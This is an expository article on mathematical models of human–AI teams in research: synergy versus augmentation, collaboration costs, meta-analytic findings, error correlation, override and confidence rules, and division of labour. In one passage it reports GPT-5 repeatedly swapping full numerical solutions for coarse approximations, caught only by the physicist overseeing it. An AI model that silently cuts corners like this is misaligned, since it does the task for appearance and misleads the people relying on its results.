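# Mathematical models of human–AI teams in discovery

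## What does it mean for people and AI to discover more together than apart?

Mathematical models of human–AI teams in discovery describe how people and AI systems search together for new results, such as proofs, hypotheses, materials, drugs or explanations. The models draw on statistics, economics and the theory of search, and few of their builders had discovery in mind. The practical question is when human oversight of AI agents raises or lowers the number or quality of discoveries. An agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by choosing its own actions, now usually a large language model with access to tools. Oversight is any human activity that can change, stop or reject what the agent does.

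In 1960 J.C.R. Licklider imagined a "man-computer symbiosis" in which people would set goals, form hypotheses and evaluate results while computers did the routine work. Two years later Douglas Engelbart proposed increasing a person's own ability to solve complex problems, with the computer as one part of a system that the person controls. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) traces the current debate over whether AI should be a teammate or a tool back to these two texts. The debate also has a quantitative side, since one can measure whether the team outperforms the person alone or outperforms each of its members alone, including the AI.

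### The parts of a discovery task

Suppose a laboratory wants molecules that block a certain enzyme, and has many thousands of candidates. Candidate i is worth v_i to the laboratory. For nearly all candidates v_i is zero, and nobody knows which are the exceptions until someone runs a test. A test costs $200, and the budget of $4,000 pays for 20 of them. Call whoever chooses the tests the team, T, and the set of candidates it chooses S(T). The value of the team is then

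V(T) = the expected sum of v_i over all candidates i in S(T).

V(H) is the value of the person working alone, V(A) that of the agent alone, and V(H,A) that of the pair. In mathematics, a candidate would be a conjecture or an idea for a proof, and the cost of a test would be the hours someone spends on it. Where tests can err, the sum accounts for quality by giving a negative v_i to a false result that the team announces as true, since other people will waste time on it.

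A person can intervene at four points. Setting the goal determines what v_i means. Criticising the plan changes S(T) before any money is spent. Intervening mid-task changes the remaining tests in light of the early ones. Judging the finished work comes too late to change S(T). A reviewer who cannot have the agent run more tests can only remove false results, so this kind of oversight can improve the quality of discoveries but not increase their number.

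Most commonly, people give feedback mainly on the AI's finished product. In *AI Agents in Scientific Teams Should Be Studied as Human-Agent Systems*, Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026) sorted 19 "AI scientists", systems that automate much or all of a research project, by how people mainly give them feedback. Seven, including AI Scientist v2 and Kosmos, get it mainly on the finished product. Four, including Google's Co-Scientist, get it at gates between phases such as hypothesis generation and experiment. Another four, including the chemistry assistant Organa, show the scientist a plan. The last four let a scientist interrupt or redirect the agent while it works. The 19 are a representative selection, not a complete list, but Emami and colleagues describe the wider literature the same way, with people setting the question at the start and auditing at the end.

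### Synergy and augmentation

A team has synergy when it does better than the best of its members would do alone:

V(H,A) > max(V(H), V(A)).

It has augmentation when the person does better with the AI than without it:

V(H,A) > V(H).

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) used these definitions in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, the best-known survey of the field. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, write synergy as two separate conditions, that the team beats the AI and that it beats the human. For them, V is the probability that a yes-or-no decision is correct. Augmentation is the second condition alone, which is easier to meet than the first whenever the AI is stronger than the human.

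In the laboratory example, suppose 20% of the chemist's picks work and 35% of the agent's do. If each working molecule counts as 1, twenty tests give expected values of V(H) = 4 for the chemist alone and V(A) = 7 for the agent alone. Now suppose the chemist replaces five of the agent's twenty picks, chosen at random, with five of her own. The team can then expect 15 × 0.35 + 5 × 0.20 = 6.25 working molecules. That is 2.25 more than the chemist would find alone but 0.75 fewer than the agent would, so the team has augmentation without synergy. A laboratory that only compared results before and after buying the agent would see a 56% improvement, but using the agent's list unchanged would have given 75%.

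Suppose instead that she can recognise weak picks, and that the five she strikes would have worked only one time in ten. The team now expects 7 − 0.5 + 1 = 7.5, and has synergy. In general, when a person replaces k of the agent's picks,

V(H,A) − V(A) = k(r − d),

where r is the success rate of her replacements and d the success rate of the picks she struck. She can be much the weaker chooser overall and still add something, so long as d is below r.

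| Who chooses the 20 tests | Working molecules expected | Against the chemist (4) | Against the agent (7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent; chemist replaces 5 picks at random | 6.25 | +2.25 | −0.75 |
| Agent; chemist replaces 5 weak picks | 7.5 | +3.5 | +0.5 |

Vaccaro and colleagues discuss a similar result from an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, which used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI on different tasks. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. On classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. Only the bird task showed synergy. Yet augmentation, the gain over the person alone, was 14 points for the hotel reviews and 9 for the birds, so judging by augmentation alone would wrongly make the hotel reviews look like the greater success.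 Vaccaro and colleagues guess that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves, but the experiment did not test this.

### The choice of baseline

Augmentation is the right thing to measure when law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. V(A) is then not an option, and the only question is whether the person should have help. Otherwise, a team should at least outperform its best single member, because that member could work alone instead.

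Even comparing the pair with each member working alone can be too lenient, because a pair has more resources than either member. A second chemist, or a second agent built differently and perhaps costing a few dollars, might also have caught the weak picks. If V(H,H) or V(A,A) is as high as V(H,A), the gain came from having a second reader, not from combining a human with a machine.

The comparison is even less favorable to the pair at equal spending. If the chemist's day costs $800, the same money could buy the agent four more tests. The agent's picks will get worse further down its list, but if those four tests succeed even one time in five, the agent alone reaches 7.8, compared with the pair's 7.5. The two break even at a success rate of one in eight. So a team can have synergy at an equal number of tests but fall behind at equal spending. Which comparison is fair depends on what is scarce.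 If the bench is full and no money could buy a twenty-first test, the fair comparison is at 20 tests.

### The cost of collaborating

Emami and colleagues put the cost into the formula. Their toy model, as they call it, defines the utility of a team of humans H and agents A as

U(H,A) = CA(H,A) − CD(H,A).

CA, the collaboration advantage, is the team's performance minus that of its best member, or V(H,A) − max(V(H), V(A)) in the notation above. CD, the collaboration disadvantage, is zero or more and measures the burden of working together, such as the tokens an agent uses for messages and the mental load on the people. U is positive when the advantage outweighs the disadvantage.

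CA and CD must be in the same unit to be compared. The careful chemist has a CA of half a molecule and a CD of $800. If a working molecule is worth $5,000, U is $2,500 − $800 = $1,700, and she should stay. If it is worth only $1,000, U is $500 − $800 = −$300, so the same oversight produces a loss even though her skill hasn't changed.

A later formula in the same paper does not fit this definition. Discussing the objection that human–agent studies may cost more than they are worth, Emami and colleagues write that the pair is justified only when U(H,A) − max(U(H,H), U(A,A)) clearly exceeds the cost of measuring it. But each U already measures a team's gain over its own best member, and the best members differ between teams. Suppose two equal chemists together find 6 molecules and two equal agents find 7.2. Ignoring collaboration costs, U(H,H) = 6 − 4 = 2, U(A,A) = 7.2 − 7 = 0.2 and U(H,A) =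 7.5 − 7 = 0.5. The two chemists score highest even though they find the fewest molecules. The comparison makes sense only with total values, V(T) minus everything the team costs. The mixed pair then leads the two agents by 0.3, which is presumably the kind of number Emami and colleagues had in mind.

The model also doesn't explain where CA comes from. Emami and colleagues conjecture that CA is largest on long, open-ended tasks whose products an experienced person can judge quickly, and that CD far outweighs it where a machine can verify the output or training data are abundant, as with protein structures. That seems plausible, but their evidence is weak, consisting of two published collaborations that they retell. In one, a complexity theorist used Gemini 3 Pro to write up a theorem he had never had time to publish, and had to correct a false assumption in a lemma. In the other, a physicist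 modelled thermonuclear burn with GPT-5 and repeatedly caught it replacing full numerical solutions with coarse approximations. Each side clearly contributed something in both cases, but neither case includes a run by the agent alone for comparison, so neither can show synergy in the sense of CA > 0.

Proxies have been proposed to make measurement easier. One uses the edit distance between what the agent wrote and what the person finally kept as a proxy for CD. Another estimates CA by having a stronger language model play the human scientist. However, if that model is stronger than the agent, it may itself be the best single member, and the team would have to beat it.

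### What the experiments have found

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. They expressed each comparison as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. On average, the combinations scored 0.64 higher than the person alone, which is augmentation. They scored 0.23 lower than the better of the person or the AI alone (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so they did not show synergy on average.

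The average combines two kinds of task whose results differed by a statistically significant amount. In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, the loss was 0.27. In creation tasks, where they produced something open-ended, the gain was 0.19, but that estimate rests on 34 effect sizes and its interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48, so there may be no gain. Discovery involves both generating candidates and choosing among them, so neither number is a safe estimate for a whole research project.

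Results depended more on whether the person or the AI was better alone. The combination outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. In more than 95% of these systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, with the power to override the AI, so in these data giving the weaker party the final say lowered performance by about half a standard deviation.

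Some of the average loss may be an artefact, because using the higher of two noisy averages as the baseline tends to set it too high. If the person and the AI both truly score 70 and each measurement has a standard error of 3, the higher of the two measurements averages about 71.7, so a team that truly scores 71 appears to do worse than the baseline. The effect matters only when the person's and the AI's scores are close, so it cannot explain much of a loss as large as 0.54.

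Those experiments mostly used older, non-generative AI, and the search for studies ended seven months after ChatGPT's release. The same three researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), have since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*. They had AI agents search for studies, screen them and extract the numbers, which produced 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. The effect size for human–AI teams is now 0.53 compared with the person alone, but −0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18) compared with the better of the person and the AI working alone. Dropping eight outlying experiments shrinks that loss to 0.20. The pattern therefore held for generative AI, though the models studied will lag behind the newest ones because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments.

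The newer review's highlighted results do not include the creation-task gain reported in 2024. Synergy was higher with some division of labour, where the person and AI handle different sub-tasks (p = 0.031, uncorrected for the number of factors tried). The review's methods also call for some caution, since a checking agent from a different model family agreed with 83% of the decisions on which papers to include, and the human checks covered 30 papers at each stage. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) offers a more hopeful reading of the older data. It re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 survey and tentatively linked higher synergy to designs that tell people how their decisions turned out.

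A more basic weakness is that only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes come with a score for the AI alone. For the rest, nobody can say whether the team had synergy. AI developers tend to leave out the team's score instead. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that AI evaluation concentrates on superhuman autonomous performance, which yields many values for V(A) and few for V(H,A).

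The 2024 survey's design also excluded tasks that a person or an AI cannot do alone, which must include some discoveries. *CentaurEval* (2025), a coding benchmark that scores the person, the AI and the pair, reports problems that only the pair could solve. Its AI-only baseline was Claude Sonnet 4, which several generations of models have since replaced. V(A) goes up with every release, so a finding of synergy can stop being true even if it was correct when published.

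### Ability alone and ability with an AI

So far H has stood for an average person. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, ask who benefits, using data on 667 people who answered reasoning questions with and without an AI. Their tool is item response theory, which test designers use to separate the ability of a person from the difficulty of a question. In its simplest form, person i answers question j correctly with probability

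1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_i − b_j))),

where θ_i is ability and b_j difficulty. For answers given with an AI, Riedl and Weidmann estimate a separate ability, κ_i. If working with an AI simply lifted everybody by the same amount, κ would be θ plus a constant and there would be no need for a second trait. They find that the two are distinct. People who are better at inferring what someone else knows and adjusting to it, an ability that psychologists call theory of mind, did better with the AI and no better without it.

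Suppose two users, Ana and Ben, face a question of difficulty 0. Ana, with θ = 1 and κ = 2, has a 73% chance of answering correctly alone and an 88% chance with the AI. Ben, with θ = 0 and κ = 1.5, has a 50% chance alone and an 82% chance with the AI. Ben gains more, but Ana still does better with the AI than he does. Riedl and Weidmann report the same pattern for users of low and high ability.

On their project page, Riedl and Weidmann report a gain over people working alone of 29 percentage points with GPT-4o and 23 with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Their paper's title refers to synergy, but in the terms used here these gains are augmentation, because the baseline is the person alone. Showing synergy would also require measuring the AI's own ability α on the same scale, and the condition would be κ_i > max(θ_i, α). With α = 1.8, the AI alone scores 86% on that question. Ana and the AI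 then have synergy, while Ben would do better to copy the AI's answer. Whether oversight helps can therefore depend on who is overseeing, even with the same AI and task.

Reports seem to conflict on whether the real pairs beat the AI. A vendor's blog post, *Your Smartest Employees Might Be Your Worst AI Collaborators* (2025), gives the study's scores as 71% for GPT-4o alone, 39% for Llama alone and 78% for people with Llama. Combined with the gains, these scores imply 55% for people alone and 84% for people with GPT-4o, so both teams would have had synergy. But the scores are second-hand and hard to reconcile with *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), which tested the same two models and probably produced the data that Riedl and Weidmann analysed. On the mathematics questions in *ChatBench*, people with GPT-4o did significantly better than people alone but significantly worse than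 GPT-4o alone.

The most likely explanation is how the AI was allowed to answer. Standard benchmarks often make a model reply with a single letter, and GPT-4o scored only 48% on high-school mathematics that way. It did far better when Chang and colleagues let it write freely and then extracted its choice. A team can easily beat the single-letter score but still fall short of the free-text one. The free-text score is the fairer baseline, since no working scientist would confine an assistant to one letter, and the mathematics results show only augmentation against it. The study used multiple-choice questions, paid participants ten cents per correct answer, and tested models from 2024, so it provides little evidence of how a team of experts and current agents would do at discovery.

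Riedl and Rosas (2026) have since argued for a stricter test in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*. They point out that comparing people alone with people plus AI does not show whether the AI added to the person's contribution, replaced it or combined with it into something new. They propose splitting the information that two sources carry about an answer into four parts: what both sources have, what only the first has, what only the second has, and what appears only when the two are combined. They call only the last part synergy. For example, suppose a molecule works if exactly one of two conditions holds, and each condition independently has a 50% chance of holding. The chemist knows whether the first condition holds, and the agent knows whether the second does. Neither can predict better than chance alone whether the molecule works, but they can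 determine the answer by combining what they know.

This is a different quantity from V(H,A) − max(V(H), V(A)). A team can beat its best member merely because each knows something useful that the other does not. If the chemist and the agent never exchange their two facts, the joint information exists but V(H,A) is still no better than a coin toss. The split is also hard to determine, because two sources give three equations for four unknowns, and researchers have not agreed on a fourth equation.

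## When do a human and an AI judge ideas better together than the better judge alone?

Suppose a chemist and an AI each say whether a hypothesis is true, and a rule combines their two answers into one. The rule can be a formula, or the chemist can decide when to override the AI. A sensible rule keeps any answer they agree on, because even if both are wrong, nothing in their answers shows it. The combined answers can therefore be more or less accurate than the better judge's only because of cases where the two disagree.

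### Counting the disagreements

Let e_H be the human's error rate and e_M the AI's (M for machine). If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on a share e_H·e_M of hypotheses. In practice some hypotheses are hard for everyone, and the AI has learned from what people wrote. The error correlation ρ measures how far the two are wrong on the same cases. It is 0 when their errors are independent and 1 when they err on exactly the same hypotheses. A yes-or-no variable such as "the human is wrong" has standard deviation √(e_H(1 − e_H)), so by the definition of a correlation the chance that both are wrong is

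b = e_H·e_M + ρ·√(e_H(1 − e_H)·e_M(1 − e_M)).

They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens at the rate

g = e_H + e_M − 2b.

The AI is right in a share s = (e_H − b)/g of these disagreements. If the rule picks the right side in a share q, the team gains g(q − s) over the AI alone. So when the AI is the better judge, the team has synergy only if q is greater than s.

If a human is 70% accurate, an AI is 80% accurate and their errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.2, both are wrong on 0.06 + 0.2 × 0.183 = 9.7% of hypotheses. They disagree on about 31%, and the AI is right in about 66% of those disagreements. Tossing a coin each time they disagree would give the team 75% accuracy, which is worse than the AI alone. A rule that is right in 75% of disagreements would give about 82.7% accuracy, and a perfect rule would give 90.3%.

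If the chemist has the last word, the same condition applies to her overrides. Each correct override adds a right answer to the AI's total and each mistaken one removes one, so more than half of them must be correct. Campagner and colleagues call this condition Human Correction. They prove that when the AI is the better judge and the team keeps the answers both agree on, Human Correction is necessary and sufficient for synergy.

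They checked the result against seven clinical studies in which clinicians judged a case, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. Radiologists read knee scans with a simulated AI that was slightly more accurate than they were. When they kept their own answer despite the AI's disagreement, they were right only 46% of the time. Across all disagreements, their final decisions were right 49% of the time, against 56% for the AI, and the team did worse than the AI alone. Endoscopists diagnosing colorectal lesions were better judges than their AI. When the two disagreed, the endoscopists' first answers were right 58% of the time and their final decisions 69%, and the team beat the endoscopists alone by about three points.

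Calculated from the published counts, ρ is about 0.04 for the knee scans and 0.36 for the colorectal lesions. The team did worse than its better member alone on the knee scans, where the human's and the AI's errors were almost independent, but better on the colorectal lesions, where their errors were clearly correlated. A low error correlation means there are many errors to correct, but someone still has to recognise them.

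In all four studies without synergy, the AI was the better judge and Human Correction failed. The clinicians in these studies kept their own answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements, so they overrode the AI often but chose the cases badly. Campagner and colleagues describe this failure as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people rely on it too much and stop correcting it, but their counts suggest nearly the opposite.

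### How a better AI shrinks the room for overrides

If the AI's accuracy rises to 95% while the human's accuracy and ρ stay the same, the two still disagree on 28% of hypotheses, but the AI is right in about 95% of those cases. Even a rule that resolved every disagreement correctly would beat the AI alone by only about 1.5 points.

| AI's accuracy | Rate of disagreement | Share of disagreements in which the AI is right | Largest possible gain over the AI (points) | Team accuracy if the rule is right in 75% of disagreements |
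|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30.7% | 66% | 10.3 | 82.7% |
| 90% | 28.5% | 85% | 4.3 | 87.1% |
| 95% | 28.0% | 95% | 1.5 | 89.5% |

With the 95% AI, the chemist sees nearly as many disagreements as before, but she is right in only one in twenty of them, down from one in three. With the 80% AI, overriding helps if she is at least twice as likely to do it when the AI is wrong as when it is right. With the 95% AI, she has to be about 18 times as likely. A rule that added 2.7 points with the weaker AI subtracts 5.5 with the stronger one, although her own judgment is no worse. This may partly explain why the survey by Vaccaro and colleagues found losses where the AI was the stronger party and the person had the final say.

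Keeping ρ at 0.2 is an assumption, and it cannot hold for every AI. The human can't be wrong together with the AI more often than the AI is wrong at all, so ρ can be at most

√(e_M(1 − e_H) / (e_H(1 − e_M))).

For the 70% human, this limit is 0.76 with an 80% AI, 0.35 with a 95% AI and 0.15 with a 99% AI. At the limit, she is wrong whenever the AI is wrong, so she cannot correct any of its errors. If her errors were independent of the 95% AI's, the largest gain would be 3.5 points rather than 1.5. Even 1.5 points is 30% of the AI's errors, which matters where mistakes have serious consequences.

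### Weighing the evidence

So far the rule's success rate q has been a given. One way to derive it is to suppose that each judge has a score for the hypothesis and not just an answer. Let each score be normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and let its mean be higher by d for true hypotheses than for false ones. This d is the judge's sensitivity. If true and false hypotheses are equally common and the judge says "true" above the midpoint, the accuracy is Φ(d/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Let r be the correlation between the two judges' noise. The best weighted sum of the scores then has sensitivity D, where

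D² = (d1² + d2² − 2r·d1·d2) / (1 − r²).

Let d1 be the larger sensitivity. Subtracting d1² from both sides gives

D² − d1² = (d2 − r·d1)² / (1 − r²).

The right-hand side contains a square, so the combination is never worse than the better judge, and the gain is zero only when d2 = r·d1.

In the running example, d1 = 1.68 for the AI and d2 = 1.05 for the human. An error correlation of 0.2 corresponds to r of about 0.35, because turning scores into yes-or-no answers weakens the correlation. D is then 1.75, and the team is 81.0% accurate. Even the best use of both scores is right in only about 69% of disagreements. A rule would need further information, such as which kinds of hypothesis each judge is good at, to be right in 75% of them. With the 95% AI and the same r, r·d1 is 1.15, close to the human's 1.05, and the gain is about a hundredth of a percentage point.

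*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of the vanishing point. In its model there are many small, equally informative cues, and each judge averages the ones they have. The judges' noise is correlated only because they share some cues. Then d2 = r·d1 holds exactly when the AI has every cue that the human has. Even a weak human judge therefore adds a little if they have a cue the AI lacks, but a fairly good one adds nothing if the AI has all of their cues.

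Outside this cue model, r·d1 can be larger than d2. The formula then shows a gain again, but the best weight on the weaker judge's score is negative. The rule uses that score to estimate the noise both judges share and subtracts the estimate from the AI's score. This is statistically valid, but a laboratory would have to know r quite precisely before giving its own chemist's score a negative weight.

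### Confidence in the experiments

The formula for D already appears, in slightly different notation, in Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), whose *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* prompted much of the later work. They asked 145 people to sort noisy photographs into 16 categories and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image classifiers of the time sorted the same 4,800 photographs. In their Bayesian model, hidden, correlated scores produce the answers and confidence ratings. They used the model to estimate the correlations and the most likely category for each photograph.

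The estimated correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a classifier, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two classifiers. A mixed pair could therefore outperform two people or two classifiers. Steyvers and colleagues call this complementarity, which is different from synergy. Their comparison answers the objection that any second reader might have done as well. But this advantage held only in a fairly narrow range, where the person and the classifier were about equally accurate.

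The mixed pairs were more accurate when the model used confidence as well as answers. On the noisiest pictures, they were 63.6% accurate with answers alone, 68.6% with the person's confidence added, and 70.7% with the classifier's confidence added instead. Accuracy reached 74.8% when the model used both confidences and corrected for the categories that the person and the classifier each tended to confuse.

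In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024) studied a task closer to judging hypotheses. Neuroscientists saw two versions of a published abstract, one with altered results, and had to pick the real one. The 171 experts made 503 judgements on 100 abstracts. Three versions of Llama 2, a language model from 2023, did the same task more accurately. A model's confidence was measured by how much more predictable one version was to the model than the other. A logistic regression then combined the answers, weighting each by its confidence. Adding a human judgement improved every team of one or more models, but without the confidence weights the improvement was not reliable.

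The experts never saw the models' answers, so the study measures what a formula can gain from the experts' judgements. This may be more than the experts could have gained by choosing when to override the models. Yáñez and colleagues also chose models that were not the best available, because they expected a vastly superior teammate to reduce the gain. The calculation with the 95% AI suggests they were right to expect this, and the experiment does not show whether neuroscientists would still improve on current models.

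An AI's confidence is useful only if it separates the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, a property that psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity. Li and Steyvers (2025) work out its value in *Beyond Accuracy*. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time on every question and follows the AI whenever its confidence implies a better chance than that. Let m be the gap between the AI's average confidence when right and when wrong, on a log-odds scale and in standard deviations. If the AI's accuracy is a, the pair's accuracy is

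0.7·[a·Φ(t) + (1 − a)·Φ(t + m)] + a·[1 − Φ(t)],

where t = (logit 0.7 − logit a)/m − m/2 marks the point at which the person switches to the AI, and logit x is the logarithm of x/(1 − x). An AI that is 80% accurate with m = 0.5 brings the pair to about 81%. One that is only 75% accurate but has m = 2 brings it to about 86%. The formula takes the person to be right 70% of the time whether or not the AI is wrong, so it leaves error correlation out and is probably optimistic. In an experiment with 110 people who judged which colour of moving dots was most common, Li and Steyvers report that people decided better with an AI of higher metacognitive sensitivity.

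### What the rule has to know

A natural proposal is to follow whichever judge is more confident, as long as both are calibrated. A judge is calibrated if the hypotheses that he or she calls 80% likely turn out to be true 80% of the time. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) show in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that calibration guarantees nothing of the kind. Here is a case with 100 hypotheses, built to show the problem:

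| Human's estimate | AI's estimate | Hypotheses | Of which true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 40 | 40 |
| 80% | 30% | 10 | 0 |
| 30% | 80% | 10 | 0 |
| 30% | 30% | 40 | 15 |

Suppose a human and an AI judge the same 100 hypotheses. Each gives 50 of them an 80% chance of being true, and 40 of those are true. Each gives the other 50 a 30% chance, and 15 of those are true. Both judges are perfectly calibrated and 75% accurate. They disagree on 20 hypotheses, all of which are false. The judge who says "true" is always the more confident one, so following the more confident judge makes the team only 65% accurate. Averaging the two estimates gives 55%, which leads to the same wrong answers. Answering "false" on every disagreement would make the team 85% accurate, but nobody could find that rule from either judge's record alone.

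The theorem of Peng and colleagues generalises this to every fixed rule that turns calibrated probabilities into a yes or a no. If such a rule is never to do worse than the *less* accurate judge, it must always follow the same judge, except when another judge is completely certain. That exception is useful in mathematics, where a person with a valid counterexample can safely overrule any AI. Elsewhere, a team needs data on how its two judges err together, which requires enough past cases with known answers.

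Those data are expensive in research. A scientist can ask a model to predict a thousand experiments in an afternoon, but learns how good the predictions were only by running the experiments. Byun and Wilder (2026) study this position in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*. Their scientist knows her own accuracy and how closely the AI's estimates track hers, but not how closely they track the truth. All she will assume is that their covariance with the truth is at least δ. If her errors and the AI's are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, she can always put some weight on the AI and be certain, on average, of a smaller error. If their errors have a positive covariance of up to γ, she can be certain only when

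γ < δ × (the share of the variance in her own estimates that is noise).

The more accurate she is, the harder this is to meet. The guarantee is also only of augmentation, not of synergy.

Byun and Wilder measured the correlation between people's errors and those of GPT-5-generation models. It was 0.22 for predicted effects in 43 social-science experiments and 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events. These are correlations between numerical errors, so they are nearer to r than to ρ. The 0.96 needs some caution because the human forecasts behind it have a mean squared error of 0.514, while answering 50% to everything would score 0.25 if outcomes are coded as 0 or 1. They also tried prompts designed to make the model err differently from people. Only one, a prompt for contrarian reasoning on the social-science experiments, made the correlation negative, and the resulting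 gain was small.

A person who ignores the correlation between her own information and an AI's estimate can do worse with the AI than without it. Amin and colleagues model someone who treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it rests partly on cues she already has. Suppose she knows two thirds of the AI's cues, and that her own information and the background knowledge each have precision 1 (precision is one divided by the variance). Alone, her expected squared error is 0.5. A weaker AI, with precision 0.5, raises her error to 0.507, though ideal use of the same AI would have lowered it to 0.483. An AI as good as she is lowers her error to 0.481, which is better than either achieves alone. An AI with precision 1.5 lowers it to 0.449, but that AI's error alone would have been 0.4.

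### Is there a critical error correlation?

In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) claim that when the correlation ρ between the judges' errors exceeds a critical value ρ*, no rule based on the judges' answers and confidence can beat the better judge. For two equally accurate judges, they put ρ* at roughly the judges' shared accuracy. In their example, two radiologists are each 75% accurate and ρ = 0.8, so they probably cannot gain from any such rule.

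The human and the AI can still do better together than alone when their errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.8. Each is wrong on 25% of scans, and both are wrong on 0.0625 + 0.8 × 0.1875 = 21.25%, so they disagree on 2 × (25 − 21.25) = 7.5%. Since they are equally accurate, each is right in half of the disagreements. A rule that picks the right one in 70% of disagreements would raise accuracy by 0.075 × 0.2 = 1.5 percentage points over either alone, and a perfect rule would raise it by 3.75. A correlation of 0.8 doesn't rule out a 70% rule, because it determines how often the two disagree, but not how well their confidence then indicates who is right.

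The claim also fails for normally distributed scores, which is how Guo and colleagues model confidence. For two equal judges with jointly normal scores, the formula above gives D² = 2d²/(1 + r), which is greater than d² for any r below 1. An error correlation of 0.8 corresponds to an r of about 0.96 and a team accuracy of about 75.2%, which is about a quarter of a point higher than either judge's accuracy alone.

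Their other formulas don't support the claim either. The general expression for ρ*, which they describe as exact only for judges close to guessing, gives 2.25 for two judges who are each right 75% of the time, but a correlation can't exceed 1. Their formula for the best team accuracy adds a positive amount to the better judge's accuracy for every ρ below 1, so there is no correlation below 1 at which it shows the team gaining nothing. For the two radiologists it gives about 84%, although even a perfect rule could reach only 78.75%. They state that formula only for correlations below ρ*, but even at ρ = 0 it gives 95.7%, which is more than the 93.75% a perfect rule would reach.

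The claim would hold under the extra assumption that, above ρ*, the better judge is always at least as likely to be right when the two disagree, however confident each is. For equal judges, this means that confidence gives no information about who is right in a disagreement. Guo and colleagues rely on a similar assumption in their proof, that both judges are practically guessing whenever they disagree, but they argue for it only as ρ approaches 1. Alternatively, forbidding negative weights in the model with normal scores would give a true critical value for the correlation between the scores, r = d2/d1. This value depends on the gap between the judges and is 1 when they are equal.

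Their data are good evidence for a more modest conclusion, that strongly correlated errors leave little to gain. Among 4,000 pairings of people and image classifiers from the experiment of Steyvers and colleagues, the pairs below the threshold gained 4.2 points on average, while those above it gained 0.3 points (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 0.8). A laboratory could reasonably use this result when choosing an AI, but an average gain too small to distinguish from zero does not show that no rule could have produced a gain.

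### What a vote on hypotheses leaves out

All these rules are for choosing between existing answers. Guo and colleagues exclude discussions in which the participants arrive at new answers, and the limits above don't apply to those discussions. Even in a yes-or-no task, the final answer can be one that neither the human nor the AI gave at first. In a small study of spinal X-rays, one of the seven clinical studies, the clinician and the AI were both wrong at first in 14 cases, and the clinician's final decision was right in 10 of them. In 16 other cases, both were right at first and the final decision was wrong. In research, the better answer is often a hypothesis that neither had proposed, and scoring accuracy on a fixed list of hypotheses leaves it out.

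Accuracy also counts every error equally, whereas one great discovery can be worth many failed tests. Suppose 20 of 1,000 hypotheses are true. The human misjudges 30% of both the true and the false hypotheses, the AI misjudges 20% of both, and their errors are independent. Testing everything the AI endorses takes 212 tests and finds 16 of the true hypotheses. Testing everything that either endorses takes 450 tests and finds about 19. The second rule classifies only 57% of the hypotheses correctly, against 80% for the AI alone, but it is better if a discovery is worth more than about 85 tests.

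## Which parts of a research project should people do, and which should AI do?

A research project consists of tasks such as choosing a question, planning experiments, running them and analysing the data. A team can divide these tasks between people and AI instead of having both answer the same question. In their review of generative AI, Vaccaro and colleagues linked higher synergy to such divisions, but did not show which division is best. The rule of giving each task to whoever does it better fails when time is scarce, handovers are slow, or one bad step can ruin the whole project.

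### Comparative advantage

Suppose an agent can plan 6 experiments in a day or analyse the data from 20, while a chemist can plan 2 or analyse 2. A finished study needs one plan and one analysis. The agent is faster at both tasks, but it could analyse 3.3 experiments in the time it takes to plan one, while the chemist could analyse only one in the time she takes to plan one. Economists say she has a comparative advantage in planning.

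| Who does what | Studies finished per day |
|---|---|
| Agent alone | 4.6 |
| Chemist only analyses, agent does the rest | 5.1 |
| Chemist and agent each do whole studies | 5.6 |
| Chemist only plans, agent does the rest | 6.2 |

The team does best when the researcher plans and the AI agent runs the analyses, even though the agent plans three times as fast as she does. Assigning the analyses to her instead is worse than having the two work separately.

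This argument holds only if the agent's time is scarce. If the laboratory can start a second copy of the agent, the two copies finish 9.2 studies a day without the chemist, and her two plans save only a third of one agent's day. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) paid human researchers $150 an hour and spent about $4 an hour on each agent. At those rates, one of the chemist's plans costs $600 and one of the agent's costs about $5. Comparative advantage is still the right guide if the laboratory pays her anyway and has no other work for her. Otherwise, she should keep the tasks that the agent does badly however much the laboratory spends on it.

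Handovers can also create exceptions to the rule. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) models a job as a sequence of necessary steps, where AI can carry out several neighbouring steps as one "chain". It shows that a firm may do best to give AI a step inside a chain even when people have the advantage at that step.

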